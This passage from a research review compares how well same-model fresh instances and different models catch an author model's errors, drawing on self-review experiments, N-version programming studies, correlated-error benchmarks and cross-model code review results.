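| Fresh session, artifact and request | 4.3 | 27.4% | 21.8% | 23.8% | 0.057 |
| Same session, second review | 5.5 | 21.0% | 22.7% | 21.7% | 0.004 |

After adjustment for the three comparisons, the fresh-session review differs significantly only from the second same-session review. If a team has already had the author model review its own work and wants another pass, these data favor a fresh session. They don't show that one fresh review beats one same-session review. The same-session reviewer found slightly more of the planted errors, but it also reported more findings that matched none of them.

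The fresh session that saw both the artifact and the original request came third, though the gap between it and the artifact-only session could be due to chance. This condition was the closest to specification-only review. Song suggests that text from the production session may anchor the reviewer even when it only states what the user wanted. Every condition missed more than 70% of the planted errors, so any advantage from clearing the context was small compared with the number missed.

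Song's first version claimed more, but it tested only the first run, in which the artifact-only session scored 37.2% and clearly beat all three alternatives. In the next two runs, that session scored 25.0% and 23.7%, and another condition ranked first each time. Song later discarded a same-session run because its records were doubtful. If that run had stayed in, all three comparisons would have been significant, so the conclusion about single reviews depends on the decision to discard it.

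The earlier cautions about Song's single-author preprint and its unverified records apply here too, and all the reviews came from one model. The artifacts were in Korean, and the same-session reviewers wrote in Korean while the fresh ones wrote in English. English may have helped the fresh reviewers reason, but the matching program compared their keywords with Korean descriptions and may have missed some of their correct findings. Nobody audited the matches, and Song did not test a stricter or looser threshold.

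The planted errors also make this a weak test of commitment. The author model had not reached them by its own reasoning or defended them during the conversation, so little in the context would lead a same-session reviewer to protect them. A stronger experiment would use mistakes the author model made unprompted during a long session. It would give the author model and fresh instances the same artifacts and the same request, in the same language.

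## Do two instances given the same specification make the same mistakes?

A fresh instance can repeat the author's mistake without having seen the author's conversation. How often it does depends on how many of the model's errors recur across sessions.

### Errors that recur in every session

In *Too Consistent to Detect*, Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025) collected a greedy answer, produced by always picking the most probable next token, and 15 randomly sampled answers from models for each factual question. If the greedy answer was wrong, they classed the error as self-consistent when all 15 samples had the same meaning and as inconsistent otherwise.

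Requiring all 15 samples to repeat an error is a strict test of whether it is systematic. If a model gives the same wrong answer in 19 sessions out of 20, the chance that all 15 samples repeat it is only 46%, so the error would count as inconsistent more often than not. However, the researchers sampled at a temperature of 0.5, which made errors more likely to count as systematic. At that setting, a model picks its most probable tokens more often than it would at a temperature of 1, so the samples agree more.

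The study covered nine Qwen and Llama models with 1 to 72 billion parameters. Larger models made far fewer inconsistent errors but about as many self-consistent (recurring) errors, or slightly more. Self-consistent errors therefore make up a larger share of the total as models grow. For example, if a small model makes 30 inconsistent and 10 self-consistent errors and a large one makes 8 and 10, the self-consistent share rises from 25% to 56%. The study did not include today's largest models, so the trend may not extend to them.

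An error that recurs across instances is hard to notice by comparing their answers. Suppose a shop's specification lets customers return goods "within 30 days of delivery", and the shop doesn't count the day of delivery. A customer who receives a parcel on March 1 can return it until March 31. The author model counts the day of delivery, so its code rejects returns after March 30. To check the code, an employee gives the specification to 15 new instances and asks each one for the last return date. If they all count the day of delivery too, they all answer March 30, and the employee has no reason to doubt the code.

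More sessions would not help, because repeated sampling can only expose variation. If a phrase has two readings and the model picks the wrong one with probability a, the chance that ten sessions do not all agree is

1 − a¹⁰ − (1 − a)¹⁰

The chance of any disagreement is 40% for a slip with a = 0.05. It is also 40% for a systematic error with a = 0.95, but in that case the sessions in the minority are right. With a = 0.999, the chance is 1%, so the most consistent errors almost never produce a disagreement that would warn the employee.

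Tan and colleagues measured this with semantic entropy, which samples ten answers to a question, groups them by meaning, and scores an error as more likely the more the answers spread across groups. Across four models and two sets of questions, its AUROC for telling errors from correct answers was 0.82 to 0.92 for inconsistent errors and 0.36 to 0.54 for self-consistent ones (0.5 is chance). It can fall below chance because self-consistent errors show almost no spread by definition, while some correct answers vary, so the method ranks the errors as more trustworthy than those correct answers.

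The researchers don't know what causes these errors, but suggest common misconceptions in the training data or biases from later stages of training. The questions alone can't explain them, since Llama-3.1-70B consistently made the same error on only 9.6% of the questions where Qwen2.5-14B consistently repeated one. These results may not apply to code, because the questions had short factual answers, whereas a specification gives a model more to reason from and a program can go wrong in more ways.

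### Twenty-seven programs for one specification

Engineers faced the same problem with human programmers. In N-version programming, several people or teams write the same program separately, and the system takes the majority output. The method works best if the programs fail independently. *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) tested whether they do.

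Students at two universities wrote 27 programs for an anti-missile system from one specification. Each program reads up to 100 radar points, checks 15 conditions, such as whether three points fit inside a circle of a given radius, and decides whether to launch an interceptor. The students could consult reference books but not one another. Each program had to pass 200 random tests, with a different set for each program so that the tests would not remove the same faults from every program. The researchers then ran all 27 programs on a million random inputs and compared their outputs with those of a trusted reference program.

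Individually, the programs were very reliable. Six never failed, and 23 of the 27 gave correct results on more than 99.9% of the inputs. But on 1,255 inputs, two or more programs failed on the same input, and on two of these, eight programs failed.

To find out how many joint failures independence would produce, Knight and Leveson used each program's own failure rate. If program i fails with probability pᵢ, the chance that no program fails on an input is

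P₀ = (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)…(1 − p₂₇)

and the chance that exactly one fails is

P₁ = P₀ × Σ pᵢ/(1 − pᵢ)

The chance of a joint failure is then 1 − P₀ − P₁. Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026), a blog post that repeats the calculation, gives about 127 expected joint failures in a million inputs. The observed number was ten times as high, about 100 standard deviations above expectation.

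About half of the faults the researchers found involved two or more programs. Four students assumed that comparing the cosines of two angles was the same as comparing the angles. This is true in exact arithmetic, but the specification required a comparison function with limited precision, so the results differed in borderline cases. More than one student overlooked one of the two arrangements in which three points lie on a straight line. This mistake caused 231 failures in one program and 37 in another, and the first program failed every time the second did. Each shared fault the researchers examined affected programs from both universities, so one school's teaching can't account for it.

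Knight and Leveson believed that none of the shared faults came from an ambiguity or gap in the specification, which engineers had already tried out in an earlier experiment. They suggested that some parts of a problem may be hard for everyone, and that testing may remove unusual faults while leaving common ones in place. Testing could have the same effect on a coding agent's work, because the agent's own tests will catch many of its slips but may be based on the same misreadings as its code.

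The result was controversial. In *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, the researchers accused some supporters of N-version programming of misdescribing their work. Other experiments found fewer shared faults. *Experiments in fault tolerant software reliability* reports on 20 programs with 61 distinct faults, of which seven were similar across programs. Most of those seven were trivial and easy to catch with proper testing. The two difficult ones came from ambiguities in the specification.

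### The same specification for coding agents

Ron and colleagues gave the original missile specification to coding agents, each made up of a model and a harness, the software that lets the model edit files and run commands. They paired 23 models with five harnesses and had each pairing write the program in Pascal, Python and Rust. They kept the 48 of 69 attempts that passed 200 tests. On a million random inputs, 27 of the 48 programs never failed, including all 11 written with OpenAI's Codex harness. The worst failed 10,469 times.

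If the programs had failed independently, there would have been 115.36 joint failures. There were 429, and most seem to come from one source. Ron and colleagues found 419 inputs on which at least two Pascal programs failed, and they also found 419 for Python and 419 for Rust. All of these inputs are among the 429, so the three sets must be almost identical. Shape of Code counted slightly more for each language, from 424 to 426, and also concluded that the failures were far from independent.

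The researchers also compared the programs in pairs, using a correlation that equals 1 when two programs fail on exactly the same inputs. It can't be calculated if either program never fails, so the table leaves those pairs out after the first column of numbers. Pairs of programs written in different languages also appear in one of the other two rows.

| Pair | All pairs | Both programs fail at least once | Identical failures | Zero or negative correlation |
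|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same harness | 221 | 52 | 34 (65%) | 6 (12%) |
| Different harnesses | 907 | 158 | 87 (55%) | 50 (32%) |
| Different languages | 761 | 146 | 81 (55%) | 40 (27%) |

Changing the harness or the language therefore left more than half of the pairs with identical failures. The first two rows together contain 121 identical pairs among the 21 programs that ever failed. That count is possible only if 16 of the 21 programs failed on exactly the same inputs and two others shared a different set of failing inputs.

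The table doesn't show how often two instances of one model make the same mistake. "Same harness" covers pairs such as Claude Opus and Claude Haiku, which both ran in Claude Code but have different weights. Each model wrote only one program per language, so Ron and colleagues have no repeated runs of one configuration to compare. The difference between 65% and 55% is also weak evidence that a shared harness matters, because all 210 pairs come from just 21 programs.

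### A hard passage and an ambiguous one

Most of the failures came from two of the 15 conditions, which test whether three points fit inside a circle of a given radius. Many programs calculated the circle that passes through all three points instead of the smallest circle that contains them. For example, the circle through (0, 0), (10, 0) and (5, 1) has a radius of 13, but a circle of radius 5 centered at (5, 0) contains all three points. If the given radius is 6, a program with this fault wrongly reports that the points don't fit.

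Ron and colleagues trace most of the errors to weaknesses in the specification, but this requirement is clearly worded. Programs must check whether a circle can contain the points, and they got the geometry wrong. Ambiguity better explains the failures on two other conditions, which test whether the angle at the middle of three points differs from a straight line by more than a given amount. The specification's glossary allows programmers to measure the angle in either direction, because both give the same answer in exact arithmetic. With the required limited-precision comparison, they can give different answers in borderline cases. Programs by Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview measured the angle in the opposite direction from the reference program, and the study still counted the resulting differences as failures.

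This passage involves both angles and limited precision, like the one where four of Knight and Leveson's students compared cosines. People and models may find some of the same passages hard, so models may share errors for reasons other than shared weights. Knight and Leveson published the specification in full, so the models may also have seen it, or discussions of it, in their training data.

### What voting can recover

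Correlated failures reduce the benefit of voting without removing it. Ron and colleagues formed all 17,296 groups of three programs and counted an input as a failure when at least two of the three got it wrong. The average number of failures fell from 387.44 for single programs to 130.99 for groups, and the share with no failures rose from 56% to 68%.

Much of this gain comes from outvoting one very bad program. Its 10,469 failures contribute 218 to the average of 387.44 failures per program. The other 47 programs average about 173 failures, much closer to the 131 for groups of three. Voting can't correct the error that the 16 programs share when at least two of them are in the same group. There are 4,400 such groups, about 81% of all the groups that failed at least once.

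The failure counts also depend on the test inputs. Shape of Code's *Impact of input distribution on faults experienced* (2026) reran a few of the programs with radar points clustered closer together, and the failure rate rose to as much as 3.9 times the original. Repeating the original test with different random numbers changed the counts by only 10% to 20%. The pattern of shared faults is therefore more informative than the exact number of failures.

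The July 2026 study by Nogueira and colleagues includes repeated runs. Twelve models each wrote five programs for every combination of 224 contest problems, five languages and three prompt styles. After discarding programs that failed any of three basic tests, the researchers measured how much voting among the rest improved results. They counted a group of programs as correct on a problem only if a majority passed every test.

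They report the result as redundancy effectiveness, which compares the actual gain from voting with the gain that independent failures would have given:

(reliability with voting − average reliability of one program) / (reliability with voting under independence − average reliability of one program)

A value of 1 means voting achieved the full gain, and 0 means it achieved none. To calculate the figure for independence, the researchers assumed that each program's failures fell on random tests. Suppose three programs each fail 3 of 30 tests. Under this assumption, each has a 10% chance of failing any given test, so a majority passes it with probability 0.9³ + 3 × 0.9² × 0.1 = 0.972. The chance that a majority passes all 30 tests is 0.972³⁰, or 43%. If all three programs instead fail the same three tests, the majority fails them too, so voting achieves none of the gain.

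With five programs, voting raised average reliability from 0.88 to 0.91. If the programs had failed independently, voting would have raised it to roughly 0.95. The effectiveness of voting, meaning the fraction of that larger gain it achieved, was 0.44 and varied with what the programs had in common.

| Programs in the vote | Three programs | Five programs |
|---|---|---|
| All groups | 0.43 | 0.44 |
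| All from one model | 0.27 | 0.24 |
| From at least two models | 0.44 | 0.44 |
| All in one language | 0.37 | 0.37 |
| All from one style of prompt | 0.41 | 0.42 |

Groups from a single model achieved only about a quarter of the possible gain, and adding two more programs from that model did not increase that share. Of these experiments, this one comes closest to comparing two instances, though it varies the language and the prompt as well as the random sampling. The row for one style of prompt suggests that rewording the instruction is a poor way to get an independent second attempt.

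The absolute reliability figures are harder to interpret. Single-model groups reached 0.94 with five programs, compared with 0.91 for mixed groups, because strong models had more programs left after the basic tests and so supplied more of the single-model groups. The starting figure of 0.88 is also much higher than the 68% of admitted programs that passed every test. Averaging by problem might account for some of that difference, but the paper doesn't explain it.

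The failures were more correlated on edge cases, such as the largest allowed input. On ordinary tests, 65.9% of pairs of programs failed together significantly more often than chance predicts, and on edge cases 71.8% did. The difference between pairs from one model and pairs from different models was also about twice as large on edge cases. Whether to count the first day of a period is a similar boundary question, but the study did not test that sort of ambiguity.

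Shared test failures can also understate how much the programs have in common. Nogueira and colleagues read about 650 partly correct programs for 15 of the problems. In one problem, which asked whether certain values on a grid were connected, 34 programs failed in 16 different patterns. Most had the same underlying fault of relying on overall quantities, such as the size of the grid, and ignoring how the values were arranged. Eleven of the 34 came from the same small Qwen model.

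### From a second author to a reviewer

All the coding studies compare authors with other authors, so they are most relevant to a check in which a fresh instance writes its own version of the function and the team compares the outputs. That check would miss the error in the return deadline if both versions counted the first day. In terms of the covariance formula, the studies show that the author's chance of error is concentrated on certain requirements, but they don't measure the reviewer's chance of missing those errors.

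A reviewer sees the code, so it has a specific interpretation of the specification to question. If the code for the return deadline adds 29 days to the delivery date, a fresh instance that would have written the same line may still notice that the specification says 30 and ask which is right. Similarly, a model that would have chosen the wrong circle might find the mistake by trying the code on a flat triangle.

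Seeing the code could also make a reviewer more lenient. A fresh instance that would have left out the first day might accept code that counts it, because the specification allows both readings. Comparing two separately written programs would expose the difference that this review missed. The rate at which two instances write the same error could therefore be higher or lower than the rate at which one misses the other's error.

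Tan and colleagues come closest to measuring detection. In one test, they gave a model the question and its own greedy answer in a new prompt, without identifying the author, and asked whether the answer was true. They used the probability the model gave to "true" as its rating. The AUROC was 0.67 to 0.85 for inconsistent errors and 0.53 to 0.75 for self-consistent ones. So the ratings could detect some of the errors that the models made every time, which semantic entropy mostly could not, but they worked less well on these than on errors that varied.

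This test was much simpler than a code review. The models had 7 to 14 billion parameters and had to answer true or false without reasoning first. A direct test on code would be easy to set up, because Ron and colleagues published their programs. Researchers could give one of the 16 programs with identical failures, along with the specification, to a fresh instance of the model that wrote it and count how often the reviewer finds the faulty circle calculation.

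Such a test would still provide little evidence about how often instances agree on the wrong meaning of an ambiguous phrase like "within 30 days". The main fault in the missile programs was a mistake in geometry, and Nogueira and colleagues chose contest problems because their specifications were precise. These studies show that separately written programs share errors even when the specification is clear, but they provide much less evidence about shared misreadings.

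A reviewer can prove that the circle calculation is wrong by working through an example. If it works through the return deadline, it gets March 30, and nothing in the specification contradicts that date. It can only report that the phrase has two readings and ask which one the shop intended. Knight and Leveson's students could email such questions, and if a question revealed a general flaw in the specification, everyone received the answer. Ron and colleagues describe no similar arrangement for the agents, and each agent had to settle on one reading to deliver a program. A fresh instance acting as reviewer doesn't have to settle on one, but none of these experiments measured how often it would raise the question.

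## Does a reviewer from another model do better?

A model from another developer may catch more of the author model's errors than a fresh instance does, either because it has different weaknesses or because it is better at finding faults. In the first case, a somewhat weaker model from another developer is worth adding. In the second, the team should use the strongest reviewer available, even if that is a fresh instance of the author model.

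### How much a reviewer adds

*When Does Verification Pay Off?* (Lu, Teehan and colleagues, 2025) studied 37 open models on nine benchmarks, which included logic puzzles, mathematics and factual questions. One model answered a question, then either the same model in a separate call or a different model judged whether the answer was correct. The judging prompt contained the question and the answer but didn't name the model that wrote the answer, so a model checking its own answers did so as a fresh instance.

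To compare reviewers, they defined verifier gain:

verifier gain = precision − solver accuracy

Solver accuracy is the share of the author's answers that are right. Precision here is the share of accepted answers that are right. Suppose an author gets 60 of 100 answers right, and the reviewer accepts 54 of those and 12 of the 40 wrong ones. Of the 66 accepted answers, 82% are right, a gain of 22 percentage points over solver accuracy. If the reviewer accepts 24 wrong answers instead of 12, the gain falls to 9 points. A reviewer that accepts everything has a gain of zero.

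The formula describes a team that discards each rejected answer and has the author try again until the reviewer accepts one. In 144 pairings of author and reviewer with up to ten attempts, the predicted gains tracked the measured ones well. But the formula overestimates the gain when errors are systematic. If the author model counts both end dates in every session, a reviewer that rejects this error nine times out of ten will keep getting the same faulty function and will eventually accept it.

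Lu and colleagues compared three kinds of review among the 21 models trained beyond the basic stage. Models gained least from checking their own answers, somewhat more from review by a model in the same family, and most from review by a model in another family. Models that solved more problems were also more likely to accept wrong answers from themselves or their family, but slightly less likely to accept wrong answers from other families. In the two Qwen families, training in reasoning also made models accept more of their own wrong answers and made them more useful as reviewers for other families.

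Lu and colleagues offer two explanations. One is that reviewers tend to accept solutions that resemble their own. Among pairs from different families, reviewers accepted more wrong answers when the two models' solutions were more alike. The other is that reasoning models already check their work while solving, so a second check finds few remaining errors. Phrases such as "let me check" or "wait" appeared in 96% of Qwen3's answers and 73% of those from the DeepSeek family, compared with 1–2% for the older Llama 3 and Qwen2.5 models. These phrases are a rough sign of checking, since Kang and colleagues found that most such reflections don't change the answer.

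The way the study averages its results may also produce part of the pattern. When a strong model reviews itself, the author is always strong, and its few errors tend to be on hard questions. When it reviews other families, the average includes weak authors, which make errors on easier questions and have more room to improve. Suppose a reviewer accepts 95% of right answers and 20% of wrong ones, whoever wrote them. Keeping only the answers it accepts raises accuracy by about 8 points for an author that is right 90% of the time and about 33 points for one that is right half the time. The reviewer is equally good in both cases, so the larger gain doesn't show that being a different model helps.

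The similarity result doesn't fully separate the explanations either, since two strong models may write similar solutions just by both being usually right. A cleaner test would keep the author fixed and compare a fresh instance of that author with an equally able model from another family. Some of the cross-family pairs also have a common origin, because the four "DeepSeek" models are Qwen models that DeepSeek trained further.

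### Finding errors without rejecting good work

Tanveer (2026), in *Reviewer Capability Governs Rejection Targeting, Not Repair Skill*, did keep the author model fixed. Google's Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite wrote one solution to each of 100 olympiad mathematics problems, and three reviewers judged the same solutions in separate calls. The reviewers were Gemini itself, OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-20b, and Llama-3.1-8B, which could solve almost none of the problems. When a reviewer rejected a solution, Gemini received the critique and revised its answer once.

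| Reviewer | Wrong answers rejected | Right answers rejected | Answers repaired | Answers spoiled | Final accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | | | | | 52% |
| Gemini, same model | 41 of 48 (85%) | 18 of 52 (35%) | 9 | 3 | 58% |
| gpt-oss-20b | 27 of 48 (56%) | 1 of 52 (2%) | 12 | 0 | 64% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 2 of 48 (4%) | 0 of 52 (0%) | 0 | 0 | 52% |

The fresh instance caught the most errors and showed no leniency toward its own model's work, but it also rejected about a third of the correct answers. After these 18 mistaken rejections, Gemini gave the same answer again 15 times and changed a right answer to a wrong one three times. If Gemini had switched to a wrong answer all 18 times, its final accuracy would have been 43%, below the 52% it reached without review.

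Accuracy improved significantly with gpt-oss-20b as the reviewer (p = 0.0005) but not with the fresh instance (p = 0.146). However, the final accuracies of 64% and 58% don't differ significantly (p = 0.238), so the study doesn't show that the other model's review led to better answers. The difference in mistaken rejections is much clearer, with 17 correct answers that only the fresh instance rejected and none that only gpt-oss-20b rejected.

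For 16 of the 100 problems, gpt-oss-20b's review was unreadable because it had hit a limit set by the provider, and Tanveer counted these reviews as acceptances. If all 16 concerned wrong answers, gpt-oss-20b caught 27 of the 32 errors it reviewed, or 84%, about the same share as the fresh instance. If all 16 concerned right answers, it mistakenly rejected one of the 36 right answers it reviewed, or 3%. So the failed reviews could explain the gap in error detection but not the gap in mistaken rejections.

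Which reviewer is better also depends on what happens after a rejection. Of the answers the fresh instance accepted, 83% were right, compared with 71% for gpt-oss-20b. The fresh instance therefore has the higher verifier gain, 31 points against 19, even though gpt-oss-20b led to higher final accuracy. A team that can easily discard rejected work and start again might prefer the fresh instance. Nearly all of gpt-oss-20b's objections were justified, so a team might prefer it if the author revises its work in response to each objection.

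We can't tell from the study whether gpt-oss-20b's careful rejections came from being a different model or from being a better reviewer. Tanveer describes it as a mid-tier model but doesn't report how well it solves these problems itself. gpt-oss-20b also seems to have done more work per review. Its condition added 2,844 tokens per problem, compared with 1,539 for the fresh instance, even though it triggered fewer than half as many revisions. Having different weights is not enough to make a model a careful reviewer, since Llama passed nearly everything.

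All three reviewers saw only the last 2,000 characters of each solution, so a reviewer that treats missing steps as errors would reject more correct answers than it would with the full solution.

### Exchanging the author and the reviewer

Xiang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-Model LLM Code Review*, had Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 (used through OpenAI's Codex tool) each review its own work and the other's. This is the design described earlier for separating a reviewer's ability from its difference from the author. Each model wrote programs for 116 medium and hard contest problems published after both models' training data ended. A reviewer with no memory of the writing session then received the problem and the draft. It couldn't run the code, and it had to return a complete program, either the original or a corrected version.

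| Author | Reviewer | Faulty drafts fixed | Working drafts broken | Final pass rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | None | | | 71.6% |
| GPT-5.5 | GPT-5.5 | 21 of 33 (64%) | 6 of 83 (7%) | 84.5% |
| GPT-5.5 | Claude | 26 of 33 (79%) | 5 of 83 (6%) | 89.7% |
| Claude | None | | | 91.4% |
| Claude | Claude | 3 of 10 (30%) | 3 of 106 (3%) | 91.4% |
| Claude | GPT-5.5 | 3 of 10 (30%) | 13 of 106 (12%) | 82.8% |

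Claude's review of GPT-5.5's drafts raised the pass rate by 18 points, but GPT-5.5's review of Claude's drafts lowered it by almost 9. Both changes remained significant after correcting for multiple comparisons. A fresh instance of GPT-5.5 also improved GPT-5.5's own drafts by 13 points, even though it shared the author's weights.

The final pass rate depended mostly on the reviewer. It was about 90% or 91% when Claude reviewed and 83% or 84% when GPT-5.5 did, whichever model wrote the draft. This suggests that the reviewer's ability mattered more than whether it was a different model from the author, at least under these instructions. Because the reviewer had to return a program, it could replace the draft with its own solution, and the result would then mostly reflect its programming skill. In one case, GPT-5.5 replaced a working program by Claude with a rewrite that failed the hidden tests.

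There are also slight signs that it mattered whether the reviewer and author were different models. Claude fixed more of GPT-5.5's faulty drafts than GPT-5.5 did, but was no better than GPT-5.5 at fixing Claude's own. We would expect this if a model has trouble detecting the errors it tends to make. There were only ten faulty drafts by Claude, though, so one more repair would change the rate by ten percentage points. Each reviewer also broke a larger share of the other model's working drafts than of its own, which suggests that reviewers may be more likely to break unfamiliar code.

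Xiang and colleagues say that their design can't fully separate the effect of the two models' order from the effect of the gap in their abilities. Some of the repairs had little to do with understanding the problem. In one, Claude removed formatting marks that had prevented the test software from reading GPT-5.5's program. The study also didn't compare review with asking GPT-5.5 for a second solution, which might have corrected some of its slips.

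For this pair of models, the cheapest way to get the best result was to have Claude write the program without a review. That cost about $0.23 per task, compared with $0.44 for a GPT-5.5 draft that Claude reviewed. A team that can choose the author model should therefore compare the cost of a second model's review with the cost of having that model write the program instead.

### One review or two

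A team can also keep the fresh instance and add a second model. Song tested this on the 30 artifacts with planted errors described earlier, all written by Claude Opus 4.6. GPT-5.4, Gemini 2.5 Pro and the lighter Gemini 2.5 Flash reviewed them. The table compares their F1 scores with those of a fresh instance.

| Reviewer | With the original request | Artifact only |
|---|---|---|
| Fresh instance of Claude Opus 4.6 | 23.8% | 28.6% |
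| GPT-5.4 | 32.3% | 32.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 26.8% | 29.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 24.0% | 27.0% |

None of the other models differed significantly from the fresh instance that saw only the artifact. Withholding the request raised the scores of both Gemini models slightly and made almost no difference for GPT-5.4. Song did not test these changes for significance, and they depend partly on how the study treats failed calls. If a failed call counts as a review that found nothing, withholding the request raises Flash's score by 0.9 points instead of 3.0. A team therefore can't tell from these results whether a reviewer from another model should see the request.

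The difference was clearer when reviews were combined in pairs. In the first run, one fresh-instance review and one GPT-5.4 review together found 85 of the 150 planted errors (56.7%), while two fresh-instance reviews found 64 (42.7%), a significant difference (adjusted p = 0.006). But a single GPT-5.4 review also found 64 errors, as many as the two fresh-instance reviews together. Song then compared the mixed pair with two GPT-5.4 reviews on the 29 artifacts without a failed call. The mixed pair found 82 of 145 errors and the GPT-5.4 pair found 76. This difference was not significant, so much of the mixed pair's advantage may have come from GPT-5.4's ability.

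As noted earlier, the fresh instance's findings overlapped less with GPT-5.4's than with those of a second fresh session, so using a different model may make the reviews somewhat more independent. However, the two models still did not find errors independently. The fresh instance found 56 errors and GPT-5.4 found 64. If their findings were independent, we would expect about 24 errors in common and 96 in total, but they had 35 in common and 85 in total. Some errors were easier for both models to find, and both missed 65.

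The study's best evidence that using another model makes a difference comes from the ten technical documents, on which every reviewer from another model scored higher than every reviewer from the author model, with F1 scores of 30% to 42% against 17% to 25%. General ability is unlikely to explain this, because even Flash did better on the documents, and it was no better than the fresh instance overall. On code, the fresh instance scored 40.7%, ahead of GPT-5.4 at 37.2% with the request and 29.8% without it. Song conjectures that the author model's knowledge of its own programming patterns helps it review code, while another model brings different expectations to a document. These comparisons cover only ten artifacts of each type, and Song reports no uncertainty intervals for them.

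The language mismatch may have lowered the fresh instance's scores, but it can't explain the whole result for documents, since the same-session reviews were mostly in Korean and also scored lower. Another weakness of the comparison is that GPT-5.4 ran as an agent that could read files in its working directory, and Song has no record of which directory that was. None of GPT-5.4's findings mention the answer files, but it may still have read them.

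A reviewer from another developer can also object because of gaps in its own knowledge. Song used an unvalidated keyword search and attributed about 9% of the other models' false alarms to such gaps. In most of those cases, the reviewer claimed that a feature or tool in the artifact didn't exist.

Evidence from real projects is harder to interpret because nobody controls who reviews what. *A Single LLM Is an Incomplete Code Reviewer* (Stone, 2026) analyzed 18 code reviews in which a software team had sent each piece of work to two to four models. A person then decided which findings were real. Of the 154 confirmed defects, 56.5% came from only one model, and the median overlap between models from different developers was about 37%.

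Claude Opus wrote some of the code and then reviewed it in new sessions. These fresh instances missed defects that other models caught, but they also found six that no other model found, so a fresh instance can add something to a panel of other models. However, a Claude model helped draft the list of confirmed defects, which could have biased the results toward Claude. No model reviewed the same code twice, so Stone can't show how much of the benefit of adding another model would also have come from a second review by the same one.

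### Errors that different models share

A second model helps less if it makes the same mistakes as the author model. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* measured how often two models choose the same wrong answer when both are wrong. On the HELM leaderboard, with 71 models and three wrong options per question, pairs of models agreed 60% of the time, compared with 33% for random choices. On a second leaderboard, with 349 open models and usually more options per question, they agreed 42% of the time, compared with 13% for random choices.

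Suppose a reviewer solves each problem itself and accepts the author's answer only if it matches its own. If the reviewer is wrong on half of the problems the author gets wrong, and chooses the same wrong answer on 60% of those, it will accept 30% of the author's errors. If it instead chose at random among three wrong options whenever it was wrong, it would accept only 17%. A real reviewer can also examine the author's reasoning, so it could accept fewer errors or more.

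Models from the same company shared more errors, but so did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies. On HELM, sharing a company added about 2 percentage points to a pair's agreement, while a one-standard-deviation increase in one model's accuracy added more than 5. On the leaderboard of open models, company and architecture mattered more than accuracy. A strong second reviewer may therefore catch more errors overall than a weak one, but share more of the author's remaining errors.

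Some of this agreement may come from the questions. Strong models get most easy questions right, so their remaining errors are more likely to involve a tempting wrong answer or a faulty answer key. *LLMs and the Madness of Crowds* (Bradley, 2024) examined 37 models on a large multiple-choice test and found that every pair chose the same wrong answers more often than random choice would predict. On seven questions, at least 36 of the 37 models gave the same answer and the key marked it wrong. On six of these questions, the key was wrong or more than one option was right.

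Faulty questions probably don't explain all of the shared wrong answers, since Bradley considers such questions exceptional. The pattern also appears in newer tests. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong answer 87% of the time on average. At least one of the 15 models was right on 98.4% of the questions, but a majority vote was right on 84.3%, less than the best single model's 90.5%. Models that share a misconception can outvote a model that is right.

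Models may consistently make the mistakes they share. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026) compared GPT-4.1 with several Claude models on 46 difficult science questions. When GPT-4.1 and a Claude model gave the same wrong answer, each usually repeated it across its own runs. The sample is very small, with as few as 12 questions that both models got wrong, and the excess agreement in that comparison was not statistically significant. If the pattern holds more widely, a second model would correct the author model's occasional errors more readily than its systematic ones, which are also the errors a fresh instance is most likely to repeat.

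These studies mostly compare models as authors. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) compares them as judges choosing the better of two responses. The errors of leading models from different developers had an average correlation of 0.42, about the same as the 0.40 among Gemini models. The correlation between leading and open models was only 0.07, but the open models were less accurate. A team may therefore have to choose between a strong reviewer that shares many of the author's errors and a weaker one that shares few. The experiment did not show why the leading models erred together.

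The developer's name is therefore a poor guide to how independent a second model will be. Tieman and Markou tested another way to predict it. They had 38 models answer the same open-ended prompts and measured how much space a compression program saved by storing two models' responses together rather than separately. The program saves more when the responses share more patterns. They then adjusted the measure for how often each character code appeared, so that it mainly reflected the order of the text.

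Pairs whose responses differed more by this measure gave the same wrong answers less often on ten separate benchmarks, even after the researchers accounted for accuracy and similarity of meaning. On a scale with a maximum of 1, agreement on wrong answers beyond what chance would predict was 0.167 for the most similar fifth of pairs and 0.086 for the least similar fifth. A team could use the measure to narrow its choice of a second model, since calculating it requires only samples of each model's output. But even the least similar pairs shared more errors than chance would predict, and the benchmarks had short, fixed answers. The team would therefore still have to test the chosen model on the author model's real mistakes.

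## When does review by the same model work well?

A different model can share the author model's errors, and it may also be a worse reviewer. If the author model is the strongest one available, a team has good reason to let it check the work too, and several leading mathematical systems do this. The argument for same-model review starts from the difference between finding an answer and checking one.

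### Why checking can be easier than producing

A model factoring 8,051 by trial division has to try 22 primes that fail before it reaches 83. Checking the answer, 83 × 97, takes one multiplication. If the author makes a mistake and reports 83 × 87, a fresh instance can multiply the two numbers, get 7,221 and reject the answer, even if it would have made the same mistake in the search. In the covariance formula, the reviewer's chance of missing the error, m, can be low where the author's chance of making it, a, is high. Sharing weights does less harm here because the two instances use them for different tasks.

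The advantage depends on what the answer contains. If the author reports that a number has no factors, the reviewer has nothing to multiply and may have to repeat the search. A proof that leaves out a case is similarly hard to check. *Hard2Verify* (Pandit, Xu et al., 2025) describes a proof by Claude Sonnet 4 that needed to cover odd and even values but covered only the odd ones. Another model accepted the step, while human graders noticed the gap. To find it, a reviewer has to work out which cases exist, which was part of the author's job.

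A new session also gets a new allowance of reasoning tokens, and a reviewer can spend all of it on checking. Huang and Yang (2025), in *Winning Gold at IMO 2025 with a Model-Agnostic Verification-and-Refinement Pipeline*, found that Gemini 2.5 Pro almost always used up its limit of 32,768 reasoning tokens on its first attempt at a problem from the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO). The first-attempt solutions they sampled were mostly poor.

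### Three models checking their own proof steps

Pandit and colleagues compared how well models write proofs with how well they check them. GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 wrote proofs for 80 recent competition problems. Mathematically trained annotators marked all 1,860 steps in 200 of the proofs and found 58% of them correct. Each model then checked its own proofs, given the problem and the steps. On all but a few problems, the share of steps a model judged accurately was higher than the share it had written correctly.

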